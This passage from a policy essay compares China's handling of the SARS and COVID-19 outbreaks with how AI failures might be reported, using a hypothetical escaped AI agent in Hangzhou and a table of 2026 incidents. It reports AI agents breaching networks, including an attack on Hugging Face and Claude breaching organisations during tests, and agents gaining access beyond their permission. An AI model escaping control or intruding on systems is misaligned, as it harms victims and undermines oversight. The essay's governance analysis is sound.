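| Later | The State Council or party leaders | At the regulator's discretion, unless another emergency rule applies | The regulator judges that the matter is closed |
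| Later | The public | No fixed deadline for an event like this | Officials decide against a warning |
| Later | The US government | No published threshold | The two sides have not agreed that this is an incident |

The company has the most freedom to withhold the news, and it can do so without lying. Its lawyers would ask whether anything was harmed, and staff could truthfully answer that they had found no harm so far. The lawyers might also disagree about when the four-hour reporting period began. The report would be due by 6 a.m. if the period began with the alarm, but by 9 a.m. if the company learned of the incident only when the logs explained the alarm.

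A cautious company might report anyway, because the measures promise leniency to operators that do and because another company might notice the probing and complain. Zhejiang's cyberspace office would then be the first government body to hear. It is also an office of the provincial party committee, so it works under local leaders as well as a national authority, like the health departments in Guangdong and Wuhan. The party secretary and governor would normally be about to leave for the NPC in Beijing, and they would not welcome news of an unfinished investigation at one of the province's best-known companies.

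The meeting could also speed up the report. Chinese companies commonly put security staff on extra shifts during the two sessions, and officials expect to hear immediately about anything that might disrupt the meetings. An engineer would be more likely to spot the escape, and a manager who hid it would take a larger risk than usual.

The national regulator collects incident reports and also controls what appears online. It said it requires prompt reports to limit the damage and to prevent "adverse social influence". It also tightened online censorship shortly before the 2026 NPC session. Its officials could therefore follow the rules, learn of the escape promptly and still see no reason to tell the public until the session had closed.

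If the agent had done more serious harm, such as disabling a hospital's records in Sichuan, the hospital would have to report it to authorities there, within one hour if its network counted as critical infrastructure. Zhejiang's officials couldn't stop that report, but it might describe only an attack from an unknown source. Investigators would then have to connect the attack to the Hangzhou company, which would take much longer if the company had decided that morning that it had nothing to report.

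If the outside server was in the United States, its owner might publish the logs before any Chinese official had commented. The US government would then have to ask the Chinese government whether someone had ordered the intrusion. Chinese officials could answer quickly and truthfully only if the company had already told the authorities about the escape.

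## Does the outbreak record predict how AI failures would be reported?

In the Hangzhou example, the company could keep news of an escaped AI agent to itself, whereas in both outbreaks officials withheld what doctors had already reported. People working on AI in China would face some of the same incentives as those officials, but different people would discover the failure and would have their own reasons for keeping quiet.

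### The argument that history would repeat itself

Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* magazine, that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Drexel and Kelley give three reasons to expect more AI accidents in China. First, Chinese people are unusually optimistic about AI. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Second, censorship produces what they call "disaster amnesia", in which the public never learns enough about an accident to demand reform. Third, the government is in a hurry to lead the world in AI by 2030. They compare this with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialization, which led to a famine that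 killed an estimated 30 million people.

The outbreaks support a separate claim about what happens after an accident. Officials who report bad news risk their jobs, so they suppress early warnings, and manageable problems become disasters. Drexel and Kelley find this pattern in the famine, in the spread of HIV through blood selling in the 1990s, in SARS and in COVID-19. They point out that before COVID-19, China had spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up like the one during SARS. They see "no reason to expect anything different" with AI.

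The HIV case is especially troubling because local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were promoted even after their conduct was known. At least one million people reportedly caught the virus by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. The party did dismiss senior officials after SARS and COVID-19, so an AI manager who knew all three cases might conclude that hiding a failure is dangerous mainly if it grows too large to conceal.

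The essay uses only examples of failure. It leaves out H7N9 bird flu, which China reported to WHO in 2013, and the two plague cases that the China CDC announced in November 2019. It also describes SARS as a single cover-up of about four months, although the health ministry knew of the disease in January 2003 and Guangdong told the public about it in February. The larger problem is applying the argument to AI. Local leaders suppressed outbreaks partly because superiors judged them on stability and growth, and they controlled the health offices that had the information. The argument applies to AI failures only if the people who know about them are in a similar position.

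Drexel and Kelley answer two other objections. China regulates AI more readily than the United States, but they argue that many of its rules serve to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the regime. China also trailed the United States in AI, but they argue that its companies could copy or steal advanced models and strip out the safety features. They accept that American developers also face a high risk of damaging failures.

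### Later versions and replies

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections" and rarely raise public awareness, so anyone thinking of coming forward expects a severe backlash and little effect. Jiang Yanyong's SARS letter had a large effect, but he was an army surgeon with unusual standing.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers for CNAS, repeats the broader argument. It finds an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China, partly because of censorship and poor crisis management. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) adds that outcompeting Chinese AI may reduce the danger more than limited safety agreements would. Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), also for CNAS, instead traces the danger to the party's use of AI as an instrument of power. It leaves uncontrolled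 autonomous behavior mostly to other researchers because such behavior may not be unique to Chinese systems.

Critics have challenged both the premises of such arguments and how they are used. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, reported that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, although it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Drexel had told Webster that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral, but that view is harder to maintain now that some of the country's leading AI thinkers have founded the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its founding a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China.

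*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists the 2023 essay among arms-race arguments that people use to justify abandoning established safety standards. This seems unfair to the essay, which urged American companies and the government to improve their own safety work. The criticism fits the 2025 CNAS report better, because that report calls for decisive technical superiority over China.

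More concern about safety won't necessarily lead to more reports. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. The authorities concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content rather than loss of control. A laboratory with that attitude would report what the rules required and probably little else. Several people the society spoke to argued that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing. If they are right, the chip controls that Drexel favors could make some accidents more likely.

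Some Chinese experts worry more about misunderstanding than about cover-ups. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection, Xiao Qian warns that governments may mistake system failures for hostile acts and calls for stronger channels of communication about major AI incidents. Another essay, published by CISS, the Tsinghua center where Xiao works, argues that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. Readers who share that view may see American claims that China is the most dangerous place for AI as part of that competition.

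### How an AI failure differs from an outbreak

The table compares AI developers with the hospitals that first saw SARS and COVID-19. "Better" means that news of an AI failure is more likely to become public, or to reach the leadership, than news of a new disease.

| Feature | Private developer | State-run project |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the failure first | Worse | Worse |
| Number of offices below the leadership | Better | Probably better, though secrecy may cancel the advantage |
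| Risk to an informant | Somewhat worse | Much worse |
| Harm visible without a report | Worse if contained, better if it reaches other networks | The same |
| Deadlines and national prestige | Worse | Worse |

Patients took both diseases to many hospitals, so no single institution could keep the news to itself. In Wuhan, Zhang Jixian, Ai Fen and a genomics company in Guangzhou each recognized part of the danger within days, and none of them had caused the outbreak. An AI developer, by contrast, may be the only one to see a failure in its own tests, and may also be to blame for it. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) makes a comparison with carmakers, which sometimes know about defects that customers and regulators can't see, and notes that organizations "cannot disclose behavior they never detect". However, engineers may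 be able to use computer logs to work out within hours what an AI agent did, whereas scientists took months to identify the cause of SARS.

A private developer's report also passes through only two offices on its way to the State Council, while a hospital's report passes through five on the territorial route. Suppose each office independently passes on bad news nine times out of ten. About 59 percent of hospital reports would then reach the State Council, compared with 81 percent of developer reports. But if the developer reports only half of its failures, the State Council would hear of only about 40 percent of them. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how the company's own decision could matter more than the number of offices above it.

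A mayor also has less power over a private company than over a public hospital, since he doesn't set its budget or appoint its managers. A state-run project may answer directly to a central body. A possible example is the work of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in Wuhan. According to *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, it is one of the state-funded institutes using the city as a test bed for AI that learns by acting in real surroundings. City officials might have little reason to hide the institute's failures, as Lv and colleagues argued about Wuhan's centrally run virology institute. But the central body would then have a motive to hide them, and central bodies suppress information too, as the health ministry did in its order to laboratories of 3 January 2020.

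Doctors who spoke out risked discipline at work or a police reprimand. An engineer at a private company could lose her job and be accused of leaking trade secrets, and the company could easily trace the leak if only a few people had access to the logs. In a state-run project, telling outsiders could be a crime under the secrecy law, as it was for doctors and journalists in early 2003. An engineer might also feel less need to speak out than the doctors did. They were trying to protect patients, colleagues and their own families, but she may believe that nobody is in danger if she has already stopped the AI agent.

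An outbreak keeps producing evidence as more people fall ill, so officials who hide one are likely to be found out. Engineers can often end an AI failure by shutting down the program, so concealing it is more likely to work. Concealment is harder if an AI agent gets into someone else's network, especially abroad, where Chinese officials can't stop the victim from publishing what happened. The victim may still not know who was responsible. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

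Outsiders can also find dangerous flaws in models that a developer has released. Remler reports that the share of harmful biology questions refused fell from 98 to 6 percent in later versions of Tencent's models, and from 96 to 7 percent in ByteDance's. The rates recovered only after public tests exposed the drop. Such tests cannot reveal failures in a model that has not been released.

China's leaders have publicly committed themselves to success in AI, so officials have a stake in the technology that they did not have in either virus. According to Remler, the new five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies. Developers also face a deadline around the Lunar New Year. In the weeks around the holiday in 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new models, and the biggest technology companies competed for users with promotions. Developers could therefore discover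 a failure in final testing shortly before the National People's Congress (NPC), in the same season as the two outbreaks. The political meetings seem mostly to have worsened delays that had other causes, so the product launch might be a stronger reason for silence than the NPC.

Prestige could have the opposite effect inside the government. Remler describes a party that tolerates no independent center of power, so its leaders should want to hear quickly about an AI system that its developers can't control.

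### Delays at American developers

Several of these disadvantages would apply to AI developers in any country, and American companies were slow to disclose failures in 2026. The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report on it, and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A dash means the date is unclear. The last column uses the latest possible date for the event and the earliest possible date for the disclosure.

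| Event in 2026 | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal, June | – | Australian government, 10 September | – | 72 days to notice |
| Intrusions involving Google's Gemini, May | – | – | Confirmed in September, after a press report | 93 days to confirmation |
| Breaches of three organizations during Anthropic's tests, from April | – | – | 30 July | 91 days from the first breach |
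| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's role by 24 July | 3 days to first disclosure |

Three of these delays are longer than the 49 days between the admission of Beijing's first SARS patient and the correction of 20 April 2003, and much longer than the 25 days between Zhang Jixian's first patients and the public warning about COVID-19.

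The comparison does not show that American developers are more secretive than Chinese officials, because the delays are counted from the event, and a company can't disclose a breach before discovering it. Waiting also did a different kind of harm in Wuhan, where the number of infected people was growing every day. And the comparison includes only failures that eventually became public. Chinese developers may have had similar ones that nobody outside has heard about. Still, a delay of two or three months at a Chinese company would not by itself be evidence of a problem specific to China.

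### What forced the disclosures

The victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. OpenAI's role was public by 24 July, when Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) called a model's behavior the most important news of the week. A Chinese victim could report an attack to the authorities, but state rules limit what it could publish about it. A foreign victim would not face those limits.

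The Gemini intrusions were confirmed after a press report. Chinese journalists have sometimes prompted confirmation too, as Yicai and Caixin did in Wuhan, but propaganda officials can stop such coverage, as Guangdong's did in February 2003. The press can therefore create pressure to disclose failures in China, but less reliably.

Anthropic's reason for disclosing is less certain. Its disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, so the attack may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar breaches in its own tests, or made it easier to admit them. Chinese developers also compete fiercely, but few have set an example for others by publicly disclosing an incident.

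It is also unclear why OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access on 10 September. Axios reported that a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that same week, but the timing is only weak evidence that the inquiry prompted the disclosure, just as it is only weak evidence that political meetings delayed disclosure of the outbreaks. China has no close equivalent to such an inquiry. The NPC has inspected how provinces enforce the disease law, and party investigators looked into Li Wenliang's reprimand, but neither is independent of the leadership. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, also investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings on 26 August. China's safety association could do the same only if the company involved cooperated.

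### Reporting to higher authorities

The outbreak record gives some reason to expect that Beijing would learn of serious AI failures. National officials learned of both diseases within weeks of the first medical reports, though they learned of COVID-19 partly through a leak. If an AI agent damaged another organization's network, the national regulator would probably hear within days, because either the victim or the developer could report it. Rules from 2021 require Chinese companies to tell the government about security vulnerabilities before they tell the public, so developers are used to reporting this kind of information to the government.

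A failure that stayed inside the laboratory would be much less likely to reach Beijing, because nobody has to report loss of control over an AI system, just as nobody had to report atypical pneumonia in early 2003. If the Asia Society is right about the authorities' priorities, officials who received a voluntary report might not see why it mattered. A state-run project would probably inform the body in charge of it, but that body could decide not to tell anyone else.

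A rule requiring developers to report loss of control over an AI system would make such failures more likely to be reported. A published case of the regulator punishing a developer for reporting late would help further, since officials had detailed reporting rules before the Wuhan outbreak and often failed to follow them. If the regulator learned of a serious AI failure in China from a foreign newspaper, that would be good evidence that even harmful incidents were not being reported to it.

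### Telling the public

The outbreak record is most useful for predicting public disclosure. Top leaders had to intervene in both outbreaks before officials told the truth, and the official death count was misleading again in the winter of 2022–23. AI developers have no clear duty to announce a failure that hasn't affected their users, so they will most likely say nothing, or say briefly that the incident is under control, until a victim or foreign journalist reveals more.

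Chinese media can discuss the dangers of AI in general terms. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes more than 60 mainland sources that covered four Western essays, often with urgent and credible summaries. But the coverage tended to avoid subjects such as party control and competition with the United States, both of which an accident at a leading Chinese company would involve.

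American developers might be just as slow to first announce a failure. The greater difference would probably come afterwards, when American journalists, legislators and outside investigators can keep asking questions.

This prediction would look too pessimistic if a Chinese developer or regulator published a dated account of an embarrassing failure within days, before outsiders knew about the failure. An announcement in the weeks before the NPC would be especially strong evidence against the prediction. Another technical paper like Alibaba's would be weak evidence, because the company could choose when to publish it. The prediction would be better supported if censors deleted engineers' posts about an incident that later proved real.

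### Telling other countries

China has a mixed record of reporting outbreaks internationally. It withheld the genome of the COVID-19 virus, but it reported H7N9 promptly once laboratories had identified it, and it answered WHO's questions within a day in November 2023. No international body can demand such answers about AI failures, as WHO can about outbreaks.

Diplomacy has been slow. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that when he was US national security adviser, negotiators spent more than a year on a simple joint statement about human control of nuclear weapons. He describes Chinese officials as inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and warns that AI capabilities are much harder to verify than numbers of missiles. Experts have had more contact. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a visit to China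 that spring to discuss loss of control, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that experts worried about such risks want countries to share information on incidents before a catastrophe.

Xiao's warning suggests one reason for China to report AI failures sooner than it reported outbreaks. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network by accident, silence might convince Washington that the intrusion was deliberate. But admitting it promptly would mean accepting responsibility before anyone had proved where the agent came from, and the American government might not believe it was an accident. China would therefore probably notify another country only after the victim had noticed something. It would be less likely to volunteer information about a contained failure, particularly in a military project.

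The Medicare case suggests that an American company might not do much better. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the government of a friendly country about access to one of its systems.

The new channel between Washington and Beijing could provide better evidence. A test exchange would show only that the channel worked. If China used it to warn the United States about an incident that the Americans had not yet detected, that would be a reason to expect much more openness in future. If China instead denied responsibility for an intrusion and logs later proved that a Chinese system had caused it, the health ministry's denial of SARS cases in Beijing would look like the better precedent.
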